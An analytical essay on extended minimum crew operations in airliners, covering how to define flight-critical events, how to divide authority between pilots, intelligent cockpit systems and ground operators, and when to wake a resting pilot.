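The first two events are equally urgent, but depressurisation is a failure of the aircraft, while a collision-avoidance command can occur when every system on both aircraft is working. The equipment detects another aircraft on a conflicting path and commands a climb or descent. This command is officially called a "resolution advisory", which is misleading because it requires an immediate response and so belongs among the warnings.

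The fuel leak is potentially more serious than the engine failure, but it may be harder to notice. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but a leak can eventually stop both. Rutten and colleagues list three ways to notice a leak: an alert, a growing imbalance between the tanks, or a fuel quantity that falls faster than it should. The last two may require a pilot to compare figures over time. Finding the leak can take even longer, and once the crew has confirmed it, the usual procedure is to land as soon as possible. A leak that will empty the tanks in 90 minutes is therefore extremely serious, but it doesn't require action in the next minute or two.

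A passenger's medical emergency sets off no alert, because the aircraft has no sensors for passengers' health. The remaining pilot learns of it from the cabin crew. It also falls outside the failure scale, but Roelen includes such events in his risk framework for eMCO by applying nearly the same five classes to the ways an event can end, whatever started it. "Hazardous" then includes a serious or fatal injury to a small number of occupants. If a death from illness counts as a fatal injury, the emergency could end as hazardous even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. Whether it is "flight-critical" depends on whether the term covers only the safety of the flight or also that of each person on board.

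The galley fault is the easiest case only because of how the table defines it. The FAA expects passenger amenities to have no safety effect when they stop working, but it also wants evidence that they cannot start a fire or otherwise endanger the aircraft. The crew would have to treat smoke from an oven as a possible fire. A system that sorted events by equipment name would put an oven that had stopped heating in the same class as one that was burning.

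### False position data without an alert

An event can also be critical when nobody on board knows it is happening. In GPS spoofing, someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that cause a receiver to calculate a false position. Rutten and colleagues cite spoofing as an example of the hardest malfunctions to detect, in which the data are wrong but within the normal range and no alert sounds. Detection then depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

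In an invented case, the false position drifts sideways by half a nautical mile a minute, and the autopilot keeps correcting for an error that does not exist. After 30 minutes the aircraft is 15 nautical miles off its route, while the map display shows it on course. If there is only empty sky there, the crew would have time to recover, but they might not if there is closed airspace or a mountain range.

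None of the three scales handles this case well. There is no alert to classify, and cruise is not a critical phase. Even the failure class is uncertain, because spoofing is an intentional act that corrupts a navigation service. The FAA has manufacturers consider outside events such as lightning and the condition of navigation services, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

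The guidance is clearer for a failure of the alerting equipment itself. The FAA treats the loss of an alert as a separate failure condition, normally a major one. Spoofing also leaves the pilot without an alert, even though the alerting equipment is working. An intelligent system could compare the satellite position with one calculated from the aircraft's own motion sensors and alert the pilot when the two diverge. Without this comparison, a lone pilot would have to detect the spoofing, and may be tired, as most captains in the A320 experiment were.

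### How the failure class depends on the crew

A deeper problem is that the failure classes depend partly on how well the crew can cope with the workload, which varies with how many pilots share it. A failure can be major if it significantly increases workload. It is hazardous if the workload becomes so excessive that the pilots can't be relied on to perform their tasks accurately or completely.

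A failure that is major for two pilots could be hazardous for one, even though the technical fault is the same. Roelen's breakdown of tasks shows why. When a system malfunctions on a two-pilot flight, the pilot monitoring reconfigures it, while the pilot flying stabilises the aircraft, manages its path and cross-checks the reconfiguration. In eMCO, the remaining pilot would stabilise the aircraft, manage its path and reconfigure the system, with help from the software but no cross-check by a colleague.

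Moving a failure from the major class to the hazardous class makes its permitted rate 100 times lower. Suppose a hydraulic failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for the major class. If it is hazardous for a pilot alone, the limit becomes once in 10 million hours. If a ten-hour flight has two single-pilot segments of two and a half hours each, one pilot is alone for half the flight. The failure would then occur with one pilot alone once in every 200,000 flight hours, which is 50 times the hazardous limit.

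The manufacturer could make the failure rarer or, as planned under the eMCO concept, design the cockpit so that one pilot can handle it more easily. If that design worked well enough, the failure might stay in the major class.

Rutten and colleagues report that when a complex system failed during a simulated eMCO segment, the workload of the pilot flying could become high, although it varied widely between crews. That pilot could complete all the recovery actions alone only if an autopilot function was available. The variation makes the failure harder to classify, because one class must apply to every crew. A class based on the average pilot would understate the severity for those who struggled.

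The FAA requires manufacturers to check, with the help of pilots and human factors specialists, that the crew will recognise the indications and can be expected to act successfully and in time. Manufacturers must also consider what happens if the response is late or absent. If the indications are recognisable and the actions do not create an excessive workload, manufacturers may assume in the safety analysis that the crew completes those actions satisfactorily. eMCO would require repeating the check with one pilot in the cockpit. Today's lavatory breaks already leave one pilot to respond when the check assumed two, but for minutes at a time instead of hours.

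It may not be possible to settle the matter by calculation. Roelen's framework represents each event as a branching sequence. A fuel leak, for example, branches according to whether the crew identifies it, isolates it and decides to land. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end, so outcomes can be compared for one pilot and two. Some of those probabilities describe human performance, and Roelen planned to take them from the scientific literature and the project's other studies. But the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, and the five crews in the A320 experiment could not have supplied these figures. Without the human performance probabilities, the diagrams can show where a second pilot would have helped, but not how much risk is added by flying without one.

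### A definition based on time

When a pilot is away from the controls, a better definition of "flight-critical" would compare the time the event allows with the time the pilot needs to return and respond. The FAA's guidance already applies a version of this idea to warnings, which should come early enough in a potentially catastrophic sequence for the crew to prevent the catastrophe with the capability the aircraft still has. By extension, an event is critical relative to an absence if the flight will lose safe options before an able pilot can return and respond.

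An "able" pilot is one who is fit and informed enough to act, as in the definition of time to return. A safe option is a course of action with adequate margins, such as reaching an airport with fuel in reserve. Losing one of several good airports does not count if another will do. The event is critical, then, if:

time until the flight loses a safe option < time to notice + time to return + time to respond

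An event is critical in this sense if the remaining pilot or the system must begin to act without the absent pilot. A non-critical event may still be a good reason to call that pilot.

We can test the definition on the six events by assuming that the remaining pilot notices each one at once and that the returning pilot needs one minute to respond. With the invented return times from the previous section, the total is 2 minutes 40 seconds for a pilot in the lavatory and 26 minutes 40 seconds for one asleep in a rest area. The times in the second column are also illustrative, except the one for depressurisation.

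| Event | Time until the flight loses a safe option | Critical if the pilot is in the lavatory? | Critical if the pilot is asleep in a rest area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid depressurisation | 15 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Collision-avoidance command | 25 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Engine failure | 4 minutes | No | Yes |
| Confirmed fuel leak | 18 minutes | No | Yes |
| Passenger medical emergency | 15 minutes | No | Yes |
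| Galley fault | No deadline | No | No |

The 15 seconds come from FAA figures cited by Rutten and colleagues. After a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can typically act for 15 to 30 seconds. For the engine failure, the deadline comes when the aircraft, still holding its altitude on one engine, has become too slow. For the medical emergency, it comes when the aircraft passes the last suitable airport for two hours.

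Suppose the aircraft with the fuel leak has 16 tonnes of fuel above its reserve, burns 5 tonnes an hour and leaks another 6. It can fly for about 87 minutes before reaching its reserve. The only suitable airport is 50 minutes behind, and every minute spent flying on adds a minute to the way back. The crew can therefore wait (87 − 50) ÷ 2 minutes, or about 18, before turning round. If the airport were straight ahead, waiting would not add to the flight time.

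The results differ from those of the earlier scales. The engine failure, the leak and the medical emergency have little in common by failure class or alert, yet all three can wait for a pilot in the lavatory but not for one in a bunk. For the leak and the medical emergency, whether they can wait for a pilot in a bunk depends on sleep inertia. If the woken pilot needed no recovery time, the total would be 6 minutes 40 seconds, and both could wait. Because the length of sleep inertia is so uncertain, nobody can classify these two events with confidence.

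The definition works better for individual tasks than for whole events. After an engine failure, someone must start the descent within minutes but may have longer to choose an airport. The remaining pilot can start the descent alone and leave part of the airport decision until the other pilot is ready. In a depressurisation, the pilot must put on the oxygen mask immediately but can plan the diversion later.

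An event may also lengthen the time a pilot needs to return, so the ordinary return time is too short an estimate for some of the events in which it matters most. In a rapid depressurisation, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within about 15 seconds. Rutten and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this is feasible. A pilot who lost consciousness could not return until the aircraft had descended, and perhaps not for some time afterwards. A violent passenger between the rest area and the cockpit could delay even a fit pilot.

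### Unknown deadlines and combined faults

The definition requires a deadline, which the crew can often estimate only roughly. If the leak in the example were 12 tonnes an hour instead of 6, the aircraft could fly for only 56 minutes, and the time left before it must turn back would fall from 18 minutes to about 3. Early in a leak, the crew might not be able to tell the two rates apart. A passenger's illness is even harder to predict, and when position data is spoofed, nobody knows there is a deadline.

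The cautious response is to use the earliest credible deadline. More events then count as critical, so the remaining pilot or the system would act alone more often, sometimes unnecessarily. A false alarm about a storm might add a few minutes of flying, whereas an unnecessary emergency descent could injure passengers. The estimated deadline also has to be revised regularly, because an event that could wait when it began may become critical while the crew watches it.

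The definition is based on time, so it doesn't measure harm. The medical emergency and the fuel leak have similar deadlines in the table, but the medical emergency threatens one passenger, while the leak threatens everyone on board. A system deciding what to do first would still need something like the failure classes.

Judging each event separately can also understate the danger. The FAA warns that failures classified individually as minor or major may have hazardous or catastrophic effects in combination. One fault can disable the backup for another, and when one pilot is away, the remaining pilot must divide their time between the faults.

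Two minor faults can be flight-critical together even if one pilot could handle either alone. Suppose each needs four minutes of a pilot's attention within the next six. One pilot handling both would need eight minutes and finish the second two minutes late. If the other pilot is in the lavatory and returns after 100 seconds, they can deal with the second fault with 20 seconds to spare. A pilot asleep in the rest area would return far too late, so the pair is flight-critical during that absence.

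## How authority can be divided when a pilot leaves

When a flight cannot wait for an absent pilot, the remaining pilot or the intelligent system must act first. Two pilots sitting side by side seldom need to agree in advance on who may do what, because either can ask the other. Once one has left, the crew and the system have to rely on permissions set beforehand.

### Ability, authority, responsibility and override

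Ability is the capacity to do a task well enough. Authority is permission to do it without first getting someone else's consent. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result, and override is the power to stop or reverse what another person or a machine is doing.

With both pilots seated, the captain has responsibility, legal authority, ability and override for almost every task. A captain in the lavatory keeps the responsibility and legal authority but cannot reach the controls, and so has neither ability nor override until back in the seat. The first officer has both ability and override. The intelligent system may also have the ability, plus whatever authority its designers and the crew have given it. It cannot bear responsibility, since nobody can suspend or prosecute software, so the people who built it, approved it and switched it on are responsible for what it does.

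An experimental Boeing system that steers an airliner between gate and runway divides authority with the pilots task by task. According to EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the software receives the controller's taxi instructions by radio, reads them back, plans a route and waits for the pilots to confirm it. It then drives the aircraft, and the pilots can disconnect it at any time. Only the read-back goes out without their approval, and they can correct a radio message but cannot retract it. The ability to override the system protects best against slow, reversible actions, and hardly protects against quick, irreversible ones like the read-back.

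### What an absent captain still answers for

The international rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". US airline rules likewise keep that pilot in charge for the whole flight.

A captain who leaves the cockpit can reasonably be held responsible for the choices that shaped the first officer's decision: leaving at that moment, judging the first officer fit to be alone, explaining the weather and fuel, setting up the automation, and coming back when called. It isn't reasonable to blame the captain for the details of a decision the first officer made in 30 seconds on the other side of a locked door. This is a practical reading of the rules, and an investigator or a court might draw the line elsewhere.

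Today's cockpits follow the principle that the captain keeps control of decisions until handing it to someone else, according to *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations*, a Chinese review by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021). The review lists as unsettled whether a ground operator acting as co-pilot may take on the captain's duties if the captain leaves the cockpit during a flight with ground support.

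A similar uncertainty can arise on board. A first officer alone at the controls may clearly put on an oxygen mask and descend, but it is less clear whether they may choose a diversion airport when the captain is two minutes away. Waiting two minutes does little harm if there is fuel to spare. In the invented rest-area case, however, the first officer would have to wait more than 25 minutes for the captain, so the two pilots should agree before the rest begins on what the first officer may decide alone.

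### Dividing tasks by skill, level and stage

The oldest method is to give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better. *Enabling Single-Pilot Operations technological and operative scenarios* (Puca and Guglieri, 2023) summarises his list as leaving reasoning and judgement to people and mechanical or precise work to machines. In a cockpit, the autopilot would hold the aircraft at 35,000 feet, and a pilot would judge whether a burning smell comes from an oven or from wiring.

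Puca and Guglieri note that the boundary has blurred over time. The list has a further weakness when a pilot is absent, because it compares the machine with a pilot who is awake and in the seat. A captain may be the best judge of smoke on the aircraft but cannot assess it while asleep.

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for dividing control between a human and a computer, to replace the choice between one and the other. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At higher levels, the computer lists options, recommends one, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects within a set time. Above those levels, it acts and then reports, and at the top level it acts and ignores the human.

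One step on this scale can matter a great deal. For *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) built software that worked through an engine shutdown checklist after engine oil overheated on a simulated A330 in cruise. Each automatic step had a delay of five to ten seconds in which the pilot could interrupt it. All four pilots who tried it worried that this was too little time to grasp what was about to happen. One suggestion was a button the pilot would press to start the automatic steps when ready.

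The button would move the system down one level, from acting unless someone objects to acting only after someone approves. A pilot in the seat can refuse under either arrangement. If nobody is there, the system acts when the countdown ends under the first arrangement, but waits indefinitely for approval under the second.

A single level of automation is still too coarse for most tasks. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For a suspected fuel leak, the software might read the tank quantities and compare them with the fuel burnt, both without approval, then recommend closing a valve but leave the pilot to close it. This division suits a pilot's absence because the remaining pilot most needs help with the tedious comparison, and a faulty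 comparison does not by itself move a valve. It can still mislead a tired pilot with no colleague to consult.

### Who changes the division during the flight

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, distinguishes three ways of activating automation. "Static" automation, such as today's autopilot, does a fixed share of the work whenever it is on. With "adaptable" automation, the pilot can change that share. "Adaptive" automation adjusts its own share to the pilot's workload or the situation.

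Before leaving for the lavatory, a captain with an adaptable system might press a button that lets the software draft replies to routine text messages from controllers. An adaptive system might start drafting them when a sensor detects an empty seat.

Vogl and colleagues point out that adjusting the automation can add to the workload of a pilot who is already overloaded. Adaptive systems avoid this but need something to measure, such as heart activity, eye movements or the phase of flight. An empty seat is much easier to detect than a high workload, but a seat sensor can't reliably show whether a pilot is available, because the pilot may have stood up only to fetch a chart or may be asleep in the seat.

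A combination would work better, in which the departing pilot declares the absence and its kind, and the sensor only catches mismatches, such as an empty seat that nobody has declared. The pilots should also decide when the absence ends, because a system that returned every task as soon as someone sat down could give a diversion decision to a captain who had woken up three minutes earlier.

### Schutte's case for starting from the pilot's role

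In *How To Make the Most of Your Human*, NASA researcher Paul Schutte (2015) rejects the idea behind Fitts's list, that each task should go to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. He argues that this wastes pilots' abilities and can even handicap them. He proposes that designers first decide why the aircraft needs a human, then give the pilot the functions that role requires, and use automation to compensate for specific human weaknesses in performing it. He also challenges the claim that removing pilots would reduce human error.

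When one pilot is asleep, the fuel checks can be assigned by fitness or by role. Software subtracts more reliably than people do, so by fitness it should do the checks and report only discrepancies. But if the remaining pilot is there to decide where to go when something unforeseen happens, that pilot needs to know the fuel state beforehand. By role, then, the pilot should do the checks and the software should catch arithmetic mistakes.

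The simulator trial by Saunders and colleagues lends this some support. Automating the checklist left the pilots with the worse task of keeping track of the computer, even though a checklist seems ideal for software because it is short, ordered and exact. One pilot complained of no longer being able to act as pilot flying while reading the display and trying to work out what the computer was doing. Another found that a long countdown draws a pilot's attention away from almost everything else.

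The software also shut down one engine without first setting the good engine to maximum continuous thrust, a step that a pilot thinking about the whole flight would have wanted. The aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude without coordination with controllers.

Because these comments come from four pilots and concern an early prototype, they can suggest problems but not measure them. Not all of them support Schutte's view. One proposal from the interviews was to have the system do the fast, accurate work and the pilot make the critical decisions, which is close to Fitts's list.

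Schutte's method needs a human who can fill the pilot's role. If neither pilot can act, human judgement is still desirable but unavailable, and fitness is the only criterion left. A rapid depressurisation comes close to this even with one pilot in the seat, because 15 seconds leaves little time for judgement. The pilot's role is therefore a good guide to what the remaining pilot should keep, but fitness is a better guide to what the software should do when no pilot can act in time.

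### Plays and working agreements

Researchers at NASA and elsewhere who study reduced crews have borrowed the idea of a "play" from team sports. A play is a named plan that sets a goal, lists the tasks and assigns each one to a human or the software. The pilot can call a play with one command instead of assigning the tasks during an emergency. A "working agreement" specifies in advance what the software may do alone, what it must propose first and what it must report.

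When the remaining pilot calls a hypothetical play named "medical diversion", the software ranks the airports within range by flying time, weather and distance to a hospital, and drafts a message to the airline. The pilot chooses an airport and speaks to the controller. Under the working agreement, the software may load the new route once the pilot has chosen, but it may not turn the aircraft.

Xu and colleagues report an early experiment with a "playbook" interface for single-pilot flying, which pilots thought helped them cooperate with the software. They also describe a NASA planner that combines weather, terrain, runway and aircraft data into a ranked list of options. Ground staff who tried it in a simulation said it reduced their workload. These ratings show that users liked the tools, but they don't measure whether flights would be safer.

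Plays are attractive for absences because both pilots can take part in the agreement while they are awake and informed. But plays cover only foreseen events, and real emergencies do not always match a play. The pilot also needs a way to refuse part of a play. In the engine trial, one pilot said they would use their command authority to leave the engine running despite the checklist. The prototype did not allow a pilot to reject one action and keep the rest, and any outside intervention switched the whole system off.

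### EASA's AI levels

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and how closely a human oversees them. In the table, the examples for levels 1B, 2A and 2B come from EASA, and the others are invented.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the human can perceive or know | Decides and acts | Highlights an unusual fall in fuel quantity |
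| 1B | Helps the human choose an action | Decides and acts | Suggests a radio frequency heard from a controller |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned in advance | Oversees and can override at any time | Steers the aircraft from runway to gate |
| 2B | Shares a goal and can exchange tasks with the human as conditions change | Oversees and can override at any time | Controls speed while the pilot controls attitude and trim |
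| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors from elsewhere | Flies a diversion while a ground operator watches |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Nothing | Continues that diversion after the data link fails |

At Level 2, EASA allows a task to go to the human or the system, but never to both at once. The human remains accountable, as today. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and EASA acknowledges that accountability will need separate thought.

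These levels depend on the human as well as the software. Suppose a Level 2A system is flying a turn around a storm while the remaining pilot watches. If that pilot falls asleep, nobody oversees the turn, and the system is in effect working at Level 3B, although its code hasn't changed. A manufacturer seeking Level 2 approval for a flight with one pilot at the controls would have to show what happens in that case. Switching the system off would keep it within its approval, but then neither the system nor the pilot would be flying the turn.

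EASA wrote in the same paper that it knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research, and included a "virtual" one called Proxima, an imaginary Level 2B co-pilot. According to AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024), Proxima would track the pilot's workload and mental and physical state, oversee navigation and communication, and identify and manage failures, and it could lower the landing gear. It would also follow the pilot's radio calls and text messages to check the flight path and "intervene where appropriate". That phrase doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate or whether the pilot could refuse, so the example describes Proxima's abilities well but not its authority.

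EASA also limits how critical such systems may be. At first it will accept components with machine learning only if they don't require either of the two strictest levels of development scrutiny, which normally apply where an error could lead to a catastrophic or hazardous failure. An intelligent system might therefore be allowed to use machine learning to recommend an airport long before it may use it to land there. The 2024 paper does not cover software that follows fixed rules.

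The binding rules are still being developed. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA presents the work on its consultation page as a response to the European Union's AI Act.

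For Level 3, which covers systems that act while no pilot can, Europe has only draft guidance and no proposed rule. The proposed new issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) explores Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent, and extends the guidance to rule-based AI. The consultation ran until 12 August 2026.

### Four answers to a departure

Under present practice, the automation gains no authority when a pilot leaves, and the remaining pilot takes over everything. This keeps responsibilities clear, because one person makes the decisions and the equipment behaves exactly as it did before. The objection is that the remaining pilot has more work. Simulator studies reviewed by Xu and colleagues found that most pilots accept the workload of flying alone in normal conditions but report a marked increase over two-pilot flying in abnormal ones. Those studies concern single-pilot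 operations, but a pilot whose colleague is asleep in a bunk is temporarily in much the same position.

The system could also take over a list of tasks while the pilot is away. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators can examine the list beforehand, and it can relieve the remaining pilot of work that is too much for one person. Saunders and colleagues conclude that a system will need more authority when an event occurs with the pilot outside the cockpit than when the pilot is there, but they leave open which tasks that authority should cover.

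A partial handover can create work. A participant in one trial described stepping in without knowing where the software had got to, and "picking up half a drill". Another objected to the lack of cross-checking. A list dividing the tasks should therefore give the system whole tasks where possible and clearly mark the step at which a task returns to the pilot, though it will still omit some situations that eventually arise.

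Authority could instead pass to an operator on the ground. In a NASA scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, one operator supports several single-pilot aircraft while all is well. If an aircraft has a problem, an operator supports only that aircraft, as a remote co-pilot. If the pilot is incapacitated, the operator takes over the captain's duties and commands the onboard systems until landing, with help from colleagues if there are other problems. Puca and Guglieri add a "harbour pilot", who assists aircraft arriving at or leaving a busy airport and so would not be needed in mid-cruise.

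The best argument for a ground operator is that a rested, qualified human can question a decision in a way that software may not. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which separating the two pilots made no significant difference to their performance in some abnormal situations, although the pilots disliked being separated. Many researchers have abandoned single-pilot designs without ground support because of the workload in emergencies.

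But a ground operator also needs time before taking over. A framework that Puca and Guglieri review recommends that operators have enough time to learn the state of the flight before they assume full control. An operator who has been watching six aircraft doesn't have to wake up or get through a door, as a resting pilot might, but still needs the briefing. That delay is acceptable when choosing an airport but far too long when responding to a depressurisation.

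The larger objection concerns the data link. *Single-pilot operations*, an opinion piece by Berendsen, a Lufthansa 747 captain, warns that the link may fail, that connecting the flight controls to a network exposes them to hackers, and that a station controlling many aircraft is a tempting target. Berendsen imagines a lone pilot who is allowed to rest in the seat on a flight from Miami to Doha. The monitoring system classes the sleeping pilot as incapacitated, and the pilot wakes to find that a ground pilot is diverting the aircraft to Tripoli and cannot give the controls back.

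Berendsen concludes that a commander on board must keep final authority. His scenario is a strong argument against a takeover that the crew cannot cancel, which supporters want partly as a defence against a hostile pilot. The argument barely applies to a ground operator who only advises. Such an operator could check the remaining pilot's choice of airport, and if the link failed, the flight would lose only a second opinion.

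The strictest option is to forbid the absence. This is feasible for planned sleep, because an airline can carry a third pilot, and it avoids relying on equipment that nobody has shown to be adequate. It is also roughly Europe's position on eMCO, since EASA does not consider equal safety sufficiently demonstrated. A general ban would fail because pilots have physical needs, and it would keep a distracted pilot in the seat or lead to a hurried departure at a worse moment. An airline can reasonably forbid absences near storms or during a change of control unit, but not throughout a ten-hour flight.

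How authority should be divided depends on the kind of absence. For a lavatory visit, current practice needs only a short list of added permissions that let the system act when a response can't wait for the pilot to return. If the pilot sleeps for two hours, the system would need a longer list and would have to do much of a second pilot's work. Until someone shows that it can, forbidding the arrangement is easier to defend.

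### A delegation made before leaving

Suppose the captain of a twin-engine airliner goes to the lavatory at 02:10 and leaves the first officer at the controls. A line of storms lies 60 nautical miles ahead, and the aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute. Before leaving, the captain sets the following terms (invented for this example) for the intelligent system, and the first officer reads them back.

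| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Hold the route and altitude. Propose turns around storms and fly them once the first officer accepts. If the first officer does not answer within 30 seconds, start the smallest turn that clears the storm. |
| Limits | At most 20 nautical miles left of the route. No turn to the right, where there is closed airspace. No engine shutdown and no change of destination. |
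| Expiry | 02:25, or earlier if either pilot cancels. |
| Recall | Call the captain if the first officer misses a prompt, or if a safe turn would exceed the limits. |

At 02:13 the nearest storm is 36 nautical miles ahead and has grown. To pass it safely, the aircraft must now be 26 nautical miles left of the route by the time it draws level with the storm. That distance is beyond the system's limit, so the system proposes the turn to the first officer and calls the captain.

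The first officer may accept at once, after clearing the turn with the controller, because the limit applies only to the software. There is also time to consult the captain, who needs 100 seconds to return, as in the earlier lavatory case. The aircraft covers about 13 nautical miles in that time, and the turn required grows from about 36 degrees to 49, which is still possible. If the first officer had not answered, the system could start turning but would have to stop at 20 nautical miles unless it had further permission to act without consent.

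When the permission expires, the system should start no new actions, finish any manoeuvre already under way, and prompt the first officer to renew or cancel the terms. If the permission lapsed outright, the system might abandon a turn halfway round a storm because a queue for the lavatory had delayed the captain past 02:25.

The same terms would not suit a long sleep, because after an hour the storms would be behind the aircraft and the limits would apply to airspace it had already passed. The remaining pilot would have to renew the delegation, perhaps at each fuel check. A captain who woke after two hours would then be responsible for a flight operating under terms someone else had set, so the system should record each renewal along with its actions.

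### Eight tasks in four crew states

The table extends this approach to eight tasks. It is an illustration, not a regulator's recommendation. "Nobody able to act" means that neither pilot can respond in time, for whatever reason. The diversion row assumes that the absent pilot is the captain.

| Task | Both seated | One away, awake | One asleep | Nobody able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the path | Autopilot flies, pilots monitor | Autopilot flies, remaining pilot monitors | Autopilot flies, remaining pilot monitors | Autopilot flies |
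| Routine radio replies | Pilot monitoring | Remaining pilot | System drafts text replies, remaining pilot sends them | System replies and reports that no pilot is responding |
| Weather deviation | Pilots decide | System proposes, remaining pilot accepts | System proposes, remaining pilot accepts | System turns within agreed limits |
| System reconfiguration | One pilot acts, the other checks | Remaining pilot acts, system checks | System carries out reversible steps that the remaining pilot approves | System carries out reversible steps |
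| Engine shutdown | Both pilots confirm | Remaining pilot acts, system checks that it is the right engine | Remaining pilot acts, system checks that it is the right engine | System, only for fire or severe damage |
| Emergency descent | Pilots | Remaining pilot, or system if there is no response | Remaining pilot, or system if there is no response | System |
| Diversion | Captain decides | Remaining pilot prepares, captain decides if time allows | Remaining pilot decides if waiting would lose a safe option | System chooses and informs controllers |
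| Landing | Pilots | Absent pilot returns first | Absent pilot wakes early enough to recover first | System |

In the table, the system may shut down an engine only when neither pilot can act, and only for fire or severe damage. The pilots who helped Saunders and colleagues design their software considered the engine master switch too significant to leave to the system alone. Shutting down the wrong engine on a twin-engine aircraft can remove all thrust, and a restart may fail. When nobody can act, leaving an engine on fire is probably worse than losing its thrust. High oil temperature is a weaker reason for a shutdown, because the engine may keep running long enough to be useful.

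The system should begin an emergency descent without waiting for a pilot, because the pilots could lose consciousness during a delay and a pilot who disagrees can stop the descent. Some airliners already give automation part of this authority. Berendsen notes that the Airbus A350-1000 can descend automatically to an altitude with enough oxygen to breathe.

Whether the captain is awake or asleep matters most for the decision to divert. If the captain is in a bunk and the decision cannot wait, the remaining pilot needs explicit permission to make it, so that doing so does not feel insubordinate.

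In the last column, the system may have authority to land the aircraft but be unable to do so. Cirrus, a maker of small aircraft, sells a jet in which any passenger can press a switch on the ceiling to make the aircraft find a suitable runway and land. Pressing the autopilot button returns control to the pilot. According to Berendsen, regulators approved the landing system under the more lenient rules for small aeroplanes. Many airliners can also land automatically, but only after pilots have chosen a suitably equipped runway, set up the approach, and extended the flaps and landing gear. If no pilot could do this work, the system could not use its authority to land.

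## When to interrupt the absent pilot

The remaining pilot and the software can manage much of a cruise, but sometimes one of them has to call the absent pilot back. A needless call interrupts the absent pilot's rest and, over time, reduces trust, but a late one can leave the remaining pilot alone with a problem that needs two people. No procedure can rule out both errors, because the decision to call has to be made before it is clear how the problem will develop.

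### What a call costs, and what waiting costs

Waking a pilot in a bunk does more harm than calling one back from the lavatory, which causes little more than discomfort. The woken pilot loses sleep and may be tired hours later at the landing. At the project workshop minuted by Ferraiuolo, Dorothee Fischer said that eMCO rest is supposed to reduce fatigue over the whole flight, and that waking people each time they enter deep sleep makes a nap less restorative. She also warned that a pilot who keeps trying to fall asleep during a limited rest may be very sleepy by the end of it. A false alarm halfway through the rest makes this more likely, because the pilot has to fall asleep again with less time left.

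A call also interrupts the pilot who makes it. Latorella (1999), in *Investigating Interruptions*, had 14 airline pilots fly descents and approaches alone in a NASA simulator resembling a Boeing 737, while messages told them to change altitude, speed or runway. They took about seven seconds to respond to a message and another five to begin the new task. When a message interrupted a procedure, roughly one procedure in two contained an error, instead of one in three, an increase of 53 per cent. Some errors mattered, such as a wrongly tuned tower frequency, but many were only steps done out of order. The simulated flights had far more events than real ones, so the error rates may be too high for ordinary flying. Still, a pilot working alone through a checklist during a system failure is in much the same position, and a call that requires several button presses and a conversation would interrupt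 the checklist at a bad time.

Waiting can be worse, because a pilot absorbed in one fault may stop watching the rest of the aircraft. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes the crash of a Lockheed L-1011 in December 1972. Its crew was so preoccupied with a faulty landing gear light that they did not notice someone had accidentally disconnected the autopilot. That aircraft had a full crew, so extra people do not by themselves prevent preoccupation. But two pilots can agree that one of them will only watch the aircraft's path, which a lone pilot cannot do.

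Waiting also removes options, such as landing at an airport the aircraft is flying away from. Because a sleeping pilot takes so long to return to the controls, the loss of these options can become unavoidable well before the problem looks urgent.

### A threshold for calling

A simple rule weighs the two kinds of cost. Call the absent pilot when:

probability that the second pilot is needed × loss from delay > cost of calling

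In an invented example, with losses measured on an arbitrary scale, leaving a pilot asleep causes a loss of 200 if that pilot turns out to be needed. Calling the pilot causes a loss of 4 through lost sleep and distraction. The expected losses are equal when the probability that the pilot is needed is 4 ÷ 200, or 2 per cent, so the remaining pilot should call whenever the probability is higher. At 5 per cent, the expected loss from not calling is 10, well above the loss of 4 from calling. At 1 per cent, it is only 2, so the remaining pilot should let the colleague sleep.

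Of the calls made at exactly 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 would be needless. Each would still be a correct decision, but a pilot woken for nothing that often will start to take calls less seriously. The harm assigned to a call should include this loss of trust. If it adds another 2 for every needless call, the threshold rises to about 3 per cent.

In the rule, "loss" means only the loss that calling the pilot could prevent. A collision-avoidance manoeuvre ends long before a sleeping pilot could reach the seat, so calling would not reduce the danger, however great it was.

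The rule simplifies one that Microsoft researchers developed for office computers. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes software that decides when to tell a user about a new email. The software estimates how likely the message is to be urgent and how fast delay causes loss. It then compares the expected loss with the expected disruption from an alert, which depends on what the user is probably doing. Users check their email periodically anyway, so the only benefit of an alert is what they gain by reading the message earlier.

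The planned end of a pilot's rest is the equivalent of checking email. Suppose the loss of 200 builds up at 5 a minute over the last 40 minutes of the rest. With only ten minutes left, a call could prevent a loss of at most 50, and the threshold would rise to 8 per cent. But the call would also do less harm, because the pilot would have less sleep left to lose.

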